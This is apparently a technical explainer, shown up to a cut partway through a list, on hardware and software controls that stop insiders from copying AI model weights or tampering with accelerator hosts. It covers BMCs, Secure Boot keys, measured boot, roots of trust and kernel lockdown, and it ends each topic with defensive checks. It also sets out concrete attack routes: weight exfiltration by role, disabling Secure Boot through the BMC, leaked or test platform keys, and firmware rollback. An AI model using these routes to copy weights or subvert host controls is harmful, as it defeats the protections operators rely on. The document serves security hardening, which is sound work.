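# Technical Controls That Limit Administrator Access on AI Compute Infrastructure

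## What an administrator can do on an AI server

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A server has to load the weights into the memory of its GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic) before the model can answer anything. The people and automated programs that install software on the server, apply updates, replace failed parts and diagnose failures hold privileged access. On an ordinary server, that access is enough to copy the weights, read what users typed, replace the software and switch off the logs that would have recorded these actions. Technical controls on administrators are hardware and software measures that remove some of these abilities while leaving the server maintainable.

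RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, singles out the weights for protection because stealing them spares a thief the computing power, data and algorithmic work needed to create the model. Someone with a copy needs only the model's architecture and modest computing power to run it, and can do so without the developer's monitoring or usage limits. The 32 experts RAND interviewed from government, the security industry and AI companies disagreed about many attack methods but agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's five-level security scale includes insider threats from level three upwards. Besides resentful staff, RAND lists employees who are bribed or extorted and job candidates planted by attackers. It also points out that measures against insiders work equally against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, so a company may want these controls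 even if it trusts all its staff.

### The parts of an accelerator host

An accelerator host is a server that contains GPUs or other AI chips, along with the processor, firmware and operating system that control them. For example, NVIDIA's published parts list for the DGX B300 includes eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel processors with 2 TB of system memory, and separate network ports for cluster traffic, storage and management.

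A model with 200 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has 400 GB of weights. Spread evenly over the eight GPUs of a host of this kind, the weights take up 50 GB per GPU, leaving more than 230 GB on each for the working state of users' conversations. One of the machine's 1.92 TB boot drives could hold four copies. At nominal speed, the weights would cross one of the 800 Gb/s cluster ports in four seconds, the 10 Gb/s host-management port in a little over five minutes, and the management controller's 1 Gb/s port in about 53 minutes. Inside the data centre, 400 GB is a small transfer. RAND expects the size of frontier weights, which it put in the terabytes, to make theft easier to notice, and that seems right for a low-bandwidth link out of the building.

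The lowest layer of the machine is the baseboard management controller, or BMC, a small separate computer for remote administration. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes BMCs as operating separately from the operating system and firmware, even when the system is shut down. On the DGX B300, for example, the main system needs at least three working power supplies to boot, and with fewer than three only the BMC is available. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, an operator who logs in to the BMC can control power, use a remote keyboard and screen, update firmware, redirect remote storage media, manage user accounts, and view event and audit logs, and in some cases download and erase them.

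Firmware is the code stored on the circuit boards. The host's firmware starts the main processors, sets up memory and devices, and passes control to the boot loader, a short program that finds and starts the kernel. GPUs, network cards and drives have their own firmware. The DGX B300 also has two data processing units, which are network cards whose processors run their own operating system. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for cloud operators, calls for boot checks on every processor that runs an operating system, including the BMC and the data processing units.

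Many hosts run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that the hypervisor directly controls each virtual machine's access to processor and memory, and that its management software starts, pauses, stops, copies and moves those machines. A customer can also rent a physical machine without a hypervisor. NVIDIA notes that this significantly reduces the access an infrastructure operator may have, but costs the most of the options it compares.

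The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, devices and every other program. The DGX B300 uses a Linux kernel from a version of Ubuntu. The GPU driver, which moves work and data to and from the GPUs, runs partly inside the kernel, with the kernel's privileges. The inference program runs above the driver, usually in a container, which packages a program with its files but shares the host's kernel. The inference program reads the weights from storage, copies them to the GPUs and answers requests. A training program runs at the same level, but it changes the weights and periodically saves new copies.

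The job scheduler, commonly Kubernetes, runs mostly on other machines. It assigns programs to hosts, and a small agent on each host starts those assigned to it.

### Root, kernel, hypervisor and physical control

Root is the most privileged user account on a Linux system. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, its processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, so root can open a weight file no matter who owns it. In *Why lock down the kernel?*, Garrett (2017) noted that a barrier already exists between users and root, and asked whether there should be another between root and the kernel. On his mjg59 blog, he argues that root is privileged but still a user, because a root process cannot directly address the kernel's memory and has to request that the kernel act for it.

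On an ordinary installation, the distinction between root and the kernel gives little protection because root can load new code into the kernel. It becomes useful once something closes that route, as kernel lockdown is meant to do. Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)* describes this Linux feature as preventing direct and indirect access to the running kernel image. Garrett gives audit policy as one reason to enforce the distinction. The kernel records what root did, so if root can rewrite the kernel, it can also falsify the record.

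A hypervisor operator works at a layer below the virtual machine and needs no account inside it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider has unrestricted ability to read the memory of the virtual machines it runs. An administrator inside a virtual machine has no equivalent power over the hypervisor. In the trust model that Chandramouli adopts, everything inside a virtual machine is untrusted, including its kernel, and the hypervisor is meant to contain it. Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts, are designed to limit the operator's access. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) lists the hypervisor and system administrators among the threats they address.

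A GPU can read and write main memory without the processor copying the data. Chandramouli warns that a virtual machine controlling such a device can direct it to any physical address, including memory that belongs to the hypervisor or another customer. A hardware unit called the IOMMU confines each device to its own region of memory, but someone has to enable it in the firmware settings. Someone who controls only those settings can therefore remove a separation that the hypervisor depends on.

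Physical access to a server gives a person a different kind of power. ANSSI assumes that an attacker with this access can read and write the contents of physical memory and can tap or alter the traffic between components. It adds that processor makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for their confidential-computing products. However, physical access alone does not let a technician sign a software release or approve a job.

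The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets someone working remotely do much of what a technician can do at the rack. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023), an intruder can use a BMC to disable the TPM (a chip that protects keys and start-up records) and Secure Boot (the firmware's signature check on boot software), and to manipulate data on any attached storage.

### Hashes, signatures and what has to be trusted

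Most controls on administrators depend on checking that a machine is running the software it should. Descriptions of these controls all use the same few cryptographic terms.

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any input into 32 bytes. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A 400 GB weight file also has a 32-byte hash, and changing one weight changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a machine that has the right hash from a trusted source can use it to verify the file.

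A digital signature links a file's hash to whoever approved the file. The signer keeps a private key secret and distributes a matching public key. Suppose a vendor signs a GPU driver and the host has the vendor's public key. If an administrator edits the driver, its hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. The administrator can't create a new valid signature without the vendor's private key. A valid signature shows who approved the file, but not whether it is safe or current. A driver with a known flaw keeps its valid signature unless somebody revokes it.

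A chain of trust extends the check across the whole start-up sequence. The firmware verifies the boot loader, the boot loader verifies the kernel, and the kernel verifies the GPU driver. If the boot loader skips its check, an altered kernel can run and accept any driver, even though the firmware's check succeeded.

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a particular security claim to hold. Under ANSSI's definition, a bug inside it can break the security of the entire system. For example, the claim that root on a host cannot read the key that decrypts the model depends on the processor, the firmware, the boot loader, the kernel and the BMC, which can replace firmware. It does not depend on an unprivileged program that graphs GPU temperature. Two claims about the same server can therefore have quite different trusted computing bases.

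Disk encryption leaves the running model exposed to an administrator. The DGX B300's cache drives encrypt everything written to them, so anyone who removes a locked drive gets only scrambled data. Once the host has unlocked the drive, though, root can read the data through the operating system. The GPUs also need decrypted weights to compute with, so a decrypted copy stays in memory for as long as the model serves users. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that organisations often encrypt data in storage and on the network but not while it is in use in memory. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes role-based access, secure servers, and encryption at rest and in transit among its weight protections for deployed models. These are sensible, but none of them hides the weights from root on the host running the model. RAND's 2024 work does recommend confidential computing for weights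 in use, but calls it harder to implement than its other urgent recommendations.

### Five kinds of administrator

ANSSI, writing with cloud customers in mind, groups the people who run the host system into one category, "malicious admin", and treats physical attackers separately. An AI company worried about its own staff needs to distinguish between kinds of administrator, because a control that stops one kind may not stop another.

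- Host root can log in to the host's operating system as its most privileged user. On-call engineers often have this access, and so do the automated tools that install updates.
- The cloud or hypervisor operator controls the layer beneath a virtual machine and may work for a different company from the one that owns the model.
- Firmware, management-controller and data-centre staff control the machine below its operating system, through the BMC or by hand.
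- The scheduler or deployment administrator chooses which program starts on which host, with what settings and what storage attached, and may have no account on the host at all.
- The approver or key administrator signs software, approves configuration, or manages the keys that decrypt the weights. This person may never touch a server.

In a small company one engineer may hold all five roles, and the separation then exists only on paper.

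An administrator could do harm in three ways: by copying the weights or users' data, by running unapproved code, or by disabling record-keeping so that nobody can later establish what happened. Unapproved code could be, for example, an altered inference program that keeps a private record of every prompt or removes a safety filter. The table shows how each role could do each of these things on an ordinary host, which has encrypted disks and normal access rules but none of the specialised controls.

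| Role | Copying weights or user data | Running unapproved code | Disabling records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host root | Read the unlocked disk or the inference program's memory | Replace any program or load new kernel code | Stop the logging service or edit local logs |
| Cloud or hypervisor operator | Read or snapshot the virtual machine's memory | Alter the machine's image before it starts, or its memory afterwards | Cut the route to the log server, or restore an earlier snapshot |
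| Firmware, BMC or data-centre staff | Start the host from other media and read any disk that unlocks automatically | Install altered firmware or switch off boot checks | Erase the BMC's logs |
| Scheduler or deployment administrator | Start a job with the weight store attached that sends the contents elsewhere | Substitute a different container | Deploy the service with logging turned off |
| Approver or key administrator | Release the decryption key to a machine of their choosing | Sign the altered program so that checks accept it | Approve a configuration that omits logging |

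The routes differ in how easy they are to detect. In the 400 GB example, someone with root on the host can read the weight file while the model keeps serving users, and the read looks much like the one the inference program performs at every start. Data-centre staff who restart the host from other media take the model offline, and the restart generally clears the copy of the weights in GPU memory, leaving only the copy on the drives. Disk encryption does help in this case, as long as the drives do not unlock automatically for whoever starts the machine. A scheduler administrator can take the weights out through a job that the system itself launches, which leaves no record of an administrator login on the host. Misuse by an approver may be the hardest to detect from the host, because every signature is valid and every check passes.

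An administrator with one role can also gain some of the powers of another. NVIDIA's instructions for the DGX B300 show an administrator using root privileges on the host's command line to change the BMC's network address. In the other direction, the BMC's remote console gives access to the host's screen and keyboard. Removing someone's root login therefore achieves little if they keep a BMC password. Altered firmware can remain after the person who installed it loses access, so NVIDIA tells cloud operators to restore the firmware on every device to a known good state, and to wipe memory and local disks, before a host passes to another customer.

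### Preventing, detecting and requiring a second person

A control can make an action impossible for a given role, reveal it afterwards, or make it depend on somebody else's agreement. Product descriptions often call all three "secure" without distinguishing them. A kernel that refuses unsigned code is a preventive control. A start-up record that lists the hash of everything loaded is a means of detection. NVIDIA calls this measured boot and says it provides an audit trail but does not prevent bad things from happening. Multiparty authorisation, which RAND lists among its measures against insiders, requires a second person's approval before someone performs a sensitive operation on the model weights.

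The value of detection depends on the outcome. If an alarm goes off ten minutes after someone has replaced the inference program, the company can restore the approved version and work out which users the altered one served. If someone has already finished copying the weights, the company cannot get them back. Prevention therefore matters more for copying than for the other outcomes. Failing that, the link should at least be slow enough for the alarm to go off before the copy is complete. RAND recommends work on physical bandwidth limits between devices that hold weights and the outside world. With a limit of 100 Mb/s, copying the 400 GB would take almost nine hours.

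Detection fails if the administrator being monitored can edit the log, so the log itself needs protection from tampering. Sending each entry immediately to a machine the administrator does not control protects the entries already sent, but an administrator with root access can still stop the host from sending more. The receiving machine therefore has to raise an alarm when entries stop arriving, which causes many false alarms on a large cluster where hosts fail every day for reasons unrelated to tampering.

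Requiring a second person's approval is attractive because it keeps the capability available for emergencies. It doesn't protect against two people who collude or one intruder with two stolen accounts, and it adds very little if the approver accepts forty requests a day without checking them. The rule also has to be enforced where the action takes place. If approvals are handled in a ticketing system but the root password works without a ticket, the requirement is only company policy. The same is true of a rule that two engineers must agree before anyone opens a root session, if either of them can reach the same console alone through the BMC.

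## Verifying firmware and the boot sequence

A server runs its firmware, a boot loader and a kernel, in that order, before any engineer can log in. Whoever controls an early stage can alter everything that loads later, including the software meant to restrict administrators. Verified boot counters this with a chain of trust, in which each stage checks the next one's signature and the start-up stops if a check fails. The usual form on servers is Secure Boot, a feature of UEFI, the firmware standard for modern PCs and servers.

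### The keys and lists behind Secure Boot

The firmware keeps its Secure Boot policy in four stores, which NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes.

| Store | What it controls | Who can authorise a change |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK), one per machine | Changes to the key-exchange keys | The holder of the platform key |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Changes to the allowed and revoked lists | The holder of the platform key |
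| Allowed list (DB) | Which boot software may run, by certificate or by hash | The holder of a key-exchange key or the platform key |
| Revoked list (DBX) | Which boot software may not run, even if the allowed list covers it | The holder of a key-exchange key or the platform key |

On a typical server, the manufacturer holds the private half of the platform key. The manufacturer and Microsoft each hold a key-exchange key. Most certificates on the allowed list are Microsoft's, because Microsoft tests and signs boot software for much of the industry. The company that bought the server may hold none of these private keys.

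At power-on, the firmware sets up the processor and basic hardware, then checks each piece of boot software before running it. This includes the small drivers that storage controllers and network cards supply for start-up. The firmware consults the revoked list first and blocks any file that matches. It runs any other file only if it matches the allowed list. The firmware then chooses a disk partition to start from and applies the same check to the boot loader, which is then responsible for checking the kernel.

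Most Linux systems have an extra stage called shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft signs. Shim has its own allowed and revoked lists, known as the Machine Owner Key lists, where Linux distributors place their certificates. A distributor can then release a new kernel without asking Microsoft to sign it.

Secure Boot covers less than this sequence suggests. NSA warns that some machines have a fast-boot mode that skips the check on components that have not changed. The default allowed list also accepts most mainstream operating systems. An administrator who can start the server from a USB stick, or from a virtual drive attached through the management controller (BMC), may therefore be able to boot an ordinary signed Linux system on which they are root, with every signature check succeeding. To prevent this, the owner has to limit the allowed list to software it has approved itself. Removing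 Microsoft's certificates also removes approval for shim and the start-up drivers on add-in cards, so the owner would have to approve replacements for whatever it still needs.

### Who can change the policy

According to Hansen Partnership's *The Meaning of all the UEFI Keys*, the firmware accepts a change to these stores only with a valid digital signature, so root on the running system cannot add a certificate to the allowed list without one. On HPE servers, the keys can also be changed from the firmware's setup menu. HPE's *Advanced Secure Boot Options* lists menu entries for deleting, exporting and resetting all the keys. A machine with no platform key installed is in setup mode and does not enforce Secure Boot.

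An administrator who can use the firmware setup menu can turn Secure Boot off, or enrol their own certificate and sign whatever they like with the matching private key. Enrolling a certificate is harder to notice because the machine still reports that Secure Boot is on. The administrator can reach the menu through the BMC's remote console or a keyboard at the rack. Machine Owner Keys have a similar weakness. Someone with root and console access can request a new key from the running system, then confirm it on the console when shim prompts them at the next boot. A setup password helps only if the people with root and console access do not know it.

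Ordinary maintenance can also lead someone to disable Secure Boot. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes a failed firmware update on a server with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The update program needed direct access to the hardware, which the kernel blocked because Secure Boot was on. Dell's solution is to disable Secure Boot in the firmware menu. A technician following that advice has a legitimate need for permission to do so, and on a fleet of several thousand servers, somebody will eventually forget to turn it back on.

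Owners of particularly sensitive machines can give each one its own platform key. This limits the damage from one stolen key, but owners must then sign every change to the key exchange keys separately for each machine.

### One signature for everything the kernel starts with

A signed kernel can still start in an unsafe way. At boot, it also takes a command line, which is a list of options, and an initial file system (initrd), which contains the first programs it runs, often including the ones that unlock the main disk. On many Linux hosts these come from separate, unsigned files, so an administrator can replace the programs that handle the disk password without invalidating the kernel's signature.

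A unified kernel image closes this gap by packing the kernel, the initial file system and the command line into one file. *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Images (UKI)*, the UAPI Group's specification for the format, describes how one Secure Boot signature protects all the parts and their combination. A small program at the front of the file, called the stub, unpacks the parts and starts the kernel.

Only the kernel is compulsory in this format, so an inspector has to look at what a given image includes. If the image has no command line, the loader may accept one from elsewhere. If it does have one and Secure Boot is on, the standard stub from systemd, a widely used set of Linux system software, ignores attempts to override it. Options can still reach the kernel by other routes:

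- Signed add-on files can append options. Their signatures do not cover their filenames, which determine the order of loading, so someone with write access to the boot partition can reorder them.
- The stub also reads extra options from a table that the firmware or hypervisor supplies, unless it detects that it is running in a confidential-computing environment. A hypervisor operator could use this table to change how a customer's signed kernel starts.
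- One image can contain several profiles, each with its own command line, and whoever starts the machine selects one.

The specification's example profiles include a regular boot, a factory reset and a storage-target mode, which offers the machine's disks to other computers. All of them carry the same valid signature, so a company that signs such an image approves every profile in it, including any that would help a hostile administrator.

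### Recording what started

Measured boot keeps its record of loaded software in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This chip has a set of platform configuration registers, each 32 bytes long when it uses SHA-256. Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers used for start-up. It can only extend them by the following rule, where || means joining two values end to end:

new register = SHA-256(old register || digest)

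Suppose a register starts at zero and the stub records a kernel, a command line and an initial file system. Writing R for the register's successive values:

- R1 = SHA-256(zero || digest of the kernel)
- R2 = SHA-256(R1 || digest of the command line)
- R3 = SHA-256(R2 || digest of the initial file system)

An administrator now deletes module.sig_enforce=1, the option that makes the kernel refuse unsigned modules. This changes the command line's digest, so R2 changes. R3 also changes, even though the initial file system is the same, because R2 is part of R3's input.

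The effect is easier to follow with small numbers, so this example replaces SHA-256 with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by three, adds the digest and keeps the last two digits.

| Item recorded | Its digest | Register, approved start | Register, altered start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 00 | 00 |
| Kernel | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Command line | 17 approved, 92 altered | 40 | 15 |
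| Initial file system | 58 | 78 | 03 |

The toy rule would be useless for security because anyone can work backwards to find an item that hides a change. For example, recording one more item with the digest 69 would turn 03 into 78. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such an item. Root can add entries to a register after start-up, using a tool such as the one described in Arch Linux's *tpm2_pcrextend* manual, but this only moves the register further from its expected value. Restarting the machine clears the register, and the start-up software then repeats its measurements.

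The real procedure for unified kernel images works the same way in register 11, with more entries. The stub records each section's name and then its contents, in a fixed order, so the people who build the image can calculate the register's final value before any machine starts it. Register 7 holds the Secure Boot keys and lists, while register 12 holds options supplied by add-ons or the firmware's table. A verifier that checks register 11 but ignores register 12 would miss an appended option.

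A separate machine can read the record remotely by sending the TPM a fresh random number. The TPM signs its register values together with that number and returns them, so an administrator cannot replay an old answer. The separate machine then compares the values with those of approved software. NVIDIA recommends this for data-centre hosts, and a similar comparison can determine whether a machine receives a decryption key.

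Secure Boot blocks untrusted code, while measured boot records what runs, so they catch different problems. If an administrator installs an unsigned boot loader, Secure Boot stops it before it runs, whereas measured boot alone would let it run and record the change in a register. If the administrator signs an altered loader with a stolen key, Secure Boot accepts it because the signature is valid. Measured boot still records the loader's different hash, but this reveals the change only if someone compares the registers. NSA adds that administrators sometimes assume disk encryption or TPM attestation implies that Secure Boot is on, although both can operate without it.

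### Hardware roots of trust

Both methods rely on the first code that runs being unaltered. Altered firmware could skip its signature checks and report the digest of the genuine version to the TPM. A hardware root of trust moves the first check into a component that an administrator cannot rewrite.

Google's version is a small chip called Titan, which sits between a processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's firmware, so it can read every byte before the processor does. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes the boot sequence. Titan holds the main processor in reset while it runs code fixed permanently in its own memory. That code tests the chip and verifies Titan's firmware, which then checks the signature on the boot firmware in flash. Titan releases the processor only if that check succeeds. It repeats the signature check whenever someone tries to write new boot firmware,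 so a person with root access on the host can't install a version that Google hasn't signed.

This arrangement still leaves Google's signers with power over the machine. Google keeps the key for Titan's firmware in an offline security module that requires several people to approve its use. Titan's protection also depends on the wiring between chips. Google says standard TPM arrangements can be vulnerable to an interposer, a device inserted between two components to change the traffic between them. A data-centre technician is well placed to attach one.

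Caliptra, an open design, addresses the wiring problem by putting the root of trust inside the processor, GPU or network chip. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the root of trust measures the chip's code and configuration, then signs the results with a key unique to that chip. Some debug settings let an operator read unencrypted data straight from the chip's registers, and a change to those settings should show up in the measurements. The specification also provides for two signatures on firmware, one from the chip's manufacturer and one from its owner. When both are required, someone who steals the manufacturer's key cannot install an update on the owner's machines with that key alone.

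Caliptra's core measures firmware and reports the results, while a surrounding subsystem or a separate chip handles updates and recovery. Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package. The specification doesn't cover factory security either, so buyers still have to trust the manufacturer to put the right secret in each chip.

### Controllers, network processors and GPUs

The Secure Boot chain on the main processor doesn't cover the BMC, which has its own flash memory and operating system and can switch Secure Boot off. NVIDIA's security researchers call BMCs a potential "compromise plane" because an intruder there can persist across every system the controller manages, in ways that may be impossible to detect. Verifying the kernel therefore gives limited assurance if the BMC is unverified.

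For the boot checks that NVIDIA asks for on BMCs and data processing units, each component needs its own chain from a root of trust to the software it loads. According to NVIDIA's attestation documentation, a separate root-of-trust chip on NVIDIA systems measures the BMC's software image and signs the result. Another machine can request that signed report through SPDM, a protocol for checking the identity and firmware of hardware components. The chips' certificates trace back to NVIDIA, which does not support replacing them with a customer's own. Customers can check the reports independently but still rely on NVIDIA to confirm which chips are genuine.

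A large system has many more components to keep track of. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* lists separate files for two kinds of management controller, the BlueField network processor, the ConnectX network card, the network switch, and the power supplies. NVIDIA's guide for the DGX B200 has separate procedures for updating the BMC and the chip that verifies it, so an operator could have the newest firmware on the BMC and an old version on the verifying chip.

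GPUs bring a further difficulty, since their drivers often come from outside the Linux distribution and lack a signature that the kernel accepts. Strzelczyk and Eidelman (2025), in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads*, give Google Cloud customers a procedure for this:

1. Generate a certificate for signing the driver.
2. Create a new virtual machine with Secure Boot off.
3. Install the GPU driver and sign it.
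4. Make a disk image from that machine and add the certificate to the image's trusted list.
5. Start GPU machines from the new image with Secure Boot on.

A script does all of this in up to 30 minutes. Secure Boot is off by default on these virtual machines, so a customer who builds the image but forgets the final step of turning it on gets no enforcement.

The procedure also creates a new privileged role. Whoever holds the private key from step one can sign another driver that the same image will accept, and that driver will run with the kernel's privileges. Anyone allowed to build images can add their own certificate. The key should therefore stay off the GPU machines, and the administrators of those machines should not be able to publish the images the machines boot from.

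Google's procedure limits root inside the virtual machine but does little against the cloud operator, because the virtual machine's TPM is software that Google provides and protects with its own hypervisor and Titan chips. The driver's signature also does not verify the GPU's firmware, which requires a measurement from the GPU's own root of trust.

### Signed software with known flaws

In 2020 researchers reported BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the boot loader on most Linux systems. It let a malformed configuration file run arbitrary code during start-up, bypassing Secure Boot. Developers released corrected and newly signed versions, but the vulnerable ones still had valid signatures, so Secure Boot continued to accept them unless a machine's revocation list included them. According to the NSA, several generations of GRUB needed entries, and some older devices did not have enough memory for the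 full list.

Defenders faced the same shortage of memory with BlackLotus, malware that exploited flaws in the Windows boot loader. There were more vulnerable loaders to revoke than many devices had room for, and the eventual repair combined patches with new checks in the boot loader. An infected machine reported that Secure Boot was active and enforcing even though the later boot stages had lost access to the lists. Linux servers that trust Microsoft's Windows certificate are also exposed, because they will accept a vulnerable Windows loader that an intruder installs. This is a good reason to remove the certificate from machines that never run Windows.

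Linux developers have since reduced the memory problem with SBAT. Boot components carry a generation number, and one short entry can reject every generation below a minimum, so nobody has to list each file's hash. But if the operator of a large cluster revokes an old loader before every host has the new one, the hosts still using the old loader will not restart.

### Leaked and test keys

The PKfail case involved test platform keys that American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, had included in its reference code for computer makers to replace. Many did not replace them, although the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". Researchers at the security company Binarly found the private half of one key in a public code repository, in an encrypted file with a four-character password.

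Binarly's *PKfail* reports untrusted platform keys in more than 10% of the tens of thousands of firmware images scanned from the previous decade, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. It counts 22 distinct keys and almost 900 affected devices, with releases running from May 2012 to June 2024. The percentages describe one company's collection, so they do not show what proportion of AI servers had the problem. Techzine notes that a vulnerability record for one of the test keys had existed since 2016.

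On an affected machine, someone with root access and the leaked private key could rewrite the lists from the operating system, without using the setup menu. A firmware update that installs a properly generated platform key fixes this. Dell already had such a fix in some product lines while another of its models still shipped with the test key, so a server's manufacturer is poor evidence that its keys are secure.

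Leaked keys for Intel Boot Guard are much harder to replace. Boot Guard secures the first firmware check by fusing a hash of the verification key into the hardware, where an administrator cannot change it and the owner can't easily change it either. Binarly (2025) links a spike in affected devices around 2023 to leaks involving the manufacturers MSI and LCFC, and found devices still using leaked keys in 2025. Fusing the hash protects it from a hostile administrator, but a leaked key may then undermine the check for the life of the machine. A buyer of accelerator hosts should ask the manufacturer, before the machines arrive, what it would do if a key leaked.

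### Older firmware reinstalled

An insider doesn't need to forge a signature if an old, flawed version of the firmware still has a valid one. Google lists this among its insider threats, describing someone who pushes firmware with known vulnerabilities to a machine and then exploits them to regain control. Its Titan chips can reject software that Google has withdrawn.

Google ties secrets to the version number of Titan's own firmware. Each version can obtain keys for itself and earlier versions, but not later ones. If version 7 has a serious flaw, Google releases version 8 and gives each machine new network credentials that only version 8 or later can decrypt. If an insider then reinstalls version 7, the chip starts normally but cannot decrypt the credentials, so the machine cannot take part in the cluster or receive users' data. The insider cannot use the old credentials instead, because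 Google revokes them when it issues new ones.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to return to an earlier firmware version. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that version 1.6.0 of NVIDIA's firmware for certain eight-GPU systems could make a GPU disappear from the machine during start-up. It also reports that systems using NVIDIA's Secure AI features cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have version 1.8.0, because NVIDIA does not support it. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the old version or only that NVIDIA advises against it. Only a refusal would limit an administrator, but it would also mean that operators have to wait for a corrected newer version to fix a bad release, which gives them more reason to try each release on a few machines first.

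### What an inspector should check

Commands run on the host can show the Secure Boot mode and the contents of its four stores, but a root user can alter their output, and BlackLotus showed that the reported status can be misleading. An inspector should therefore ask for a signed TPM report that includes register 7 and verify it on a machine the host's administrators do not control.

- Secure Boot should be enforcing. Setup, audit and permissive modes do not enforce anything, and the compatibility module for older boot software should be off.
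- The platform key should belong to the manufacturer or the owner, with no test certificate anywhere in the stores. Some firmware helps with this check: Lenovo's *View Secure Boot Keys* page shows whether keys are factory defaults, customised or absent.
- Every certificate on the allowed list should have a known owner and a current purpose. The revoked list should match the latest published one, as far as the machine's memory permits.
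- Microsoft's certificates from 2011 were close to expiry when the NSA wrote in December 2025, and the move to their 2023 replacements was still in progress. A host that trusts only the 2011 certificates will reject software with only a 2023 signature, which may tempt someone to switch Secure Boot off.
- The inspector needs the names of everyone who can open the setup menu, including through the BMC, and everyone who can sign drivers or publish boot images. Overlap between those lists and the host's administrators weakens the control.
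- Unified kernel images should contain a command line. Someone should have reviewed every signed profile and add-on, and the verifier should check register 12 as well as register 11.
- The firmware inventory should cover the BMC, network processors, GPUs and their roots of trust, with a minimum permitted version for each.

An inspector can easily test some of these points on a spare host by asking an administrator to boot an unsigned image, then boot a mainstream Linux installer with a valid signature, and then reinstall last year's BMC firmware. A machine with default settings will probably refuse the unsigned image and accept the installer.

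## Stopping root from changing the running kernel

Secure Boot checks the kernel only once, before it starts. On an ordinary Linux system, root can change the kernel after that. Garrett, a Linux developer who spent seven years on a countermeasure, explained the problem on his mjg59 blog in 2020. Even if root cannot replace the kernel file on disk, root can patch the copy in memory and install a program that reapplies the patch after every restart, so the host runs an altered kernel even though all the signatures are valid.

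Kernel lockdown, added in Linux 5.4, closes the interfaces that root could use to change the running kernel. It was originally meant to give more assurance that the running kernel is still the one that booted. According to *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)* (Garrett, 2026), the boundary between root and the kernel used to exist mainly for reliability, so that a faulty program running as root crashed only itself. Hardening that boundary achieved little while root could install a backdoored kernel and reboot. Secure Boot blocked that route, which made the remaining ones worth closing.

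### How root reaches the kernel

Since root's programs cannot touch kernel memory directly, root has to get the kernel, or a device, to make the change. A system without lockdown offers several ways to do so:

- A kernel module is a file of code that the kernel loads into itself, usually a device driver. Root can write one that makes any change at all.
- The special file /dev/mem exposes the machine's physical memory, including the kernel's.
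- A feature called kexec starts another kernel directly from the running one. The firmware plays no part, so Secure Boot does not check the new kernel.
- Root can take direct control of a device such as a network card and instruct it to overwrite kernel memory.
- Model-specific registers (MSRs) are settings inside the processor that change how it behaves, and root can use them to break the boundary.
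- The kernel runs small pieces of code from ACPI tables, which normally come from the firmware and describe the hardware. Root can supply a replacement table whose code overwrites the kernel.

Hibernation gives root a less obvious way to change the kernel. A hibernating machine saves its memory to the swap partition, a reserved area of the disk, and copies it back at the next start. Garrett points out that root can write a forged memory image there and restart, and the kernel will load it. Encrypting the partition doesn't help because root already has access to the decrypted version. Lockdown therefore blocks hibernation too, which inconveniences laptop users, but the operator of an accelerator host loses almost nothing.

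### Integrity and confidentiality modes

Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops root from changing the kernel. Confidentiality mode also stops root from reading kernel memory, which may contain secrets. Garrett's example is a signing key that Linux uses to detect changes to files made while the system was not running.

Linux man-pages lists the restricted interfaces without sorting them by mode. The kernel's source code assigns the main ones as follows.

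| Interface | Can root use it in integrity mode? | Can root use it in confidentiality mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Only with a valid signature | Only with a valid signature |
| Replacement kernels through kexec | Only with a valid signature | Only with a valid signature |
| Physical memory through /dev/mem | No | No |
| Direct control of devices | No | No |
| Model-specific registers | Reading only | Reading only |
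| debugfs, a collection of debugging controls | Almost none of it | Almost none of it |
| /proc/kcore, a live view of kernel memory | Yes | No |
| Kernel probes and tracing files | Yes | No |
| eBPF programs, described below | Yes, but they cannot write to other programs' memory | Yes, but they also cannot read kernel memory freely |

The only exception to the signature rule is for a module or replacement kernel that passes IMA, a Linux feature that checks files against a policy.

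According to Linux man-pages, lockdown turns on automatically when a machine starts in Secure Boot mode. This behavior has come from patches that Linux distributors add to their kernels, so a company that compiles its own kernel should set the mode explicitly. Readers of the mjg59 post found that root could raise the mode on a running system but not lower it, and that a reboot reset it to "none".

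The lockdown setting is more durable on the kernel's command line. The command line can also list which security modules to start, and lockdown stays off if that list omits it. Anyone who can edit an unsigned command line can therefore switch lockdown off at the next start. Putting both options inside a signed unified kernel image prevents this, and a remote verifier can check them using the TPM's register 11.

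### Who signs the GPU driver

The part of the GPU driver that runs inside the kernel is a set of modules, so under lockdown it needs a signature that the kernel accepts. Three parties commonly provide one:

- The Linux distributor can sign it. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, publishes ready-built NVIDIA modules with its own signature.
- The machine's owner can sign it, usually on a separate build server. Google's procedure for its cloud customers is an example.
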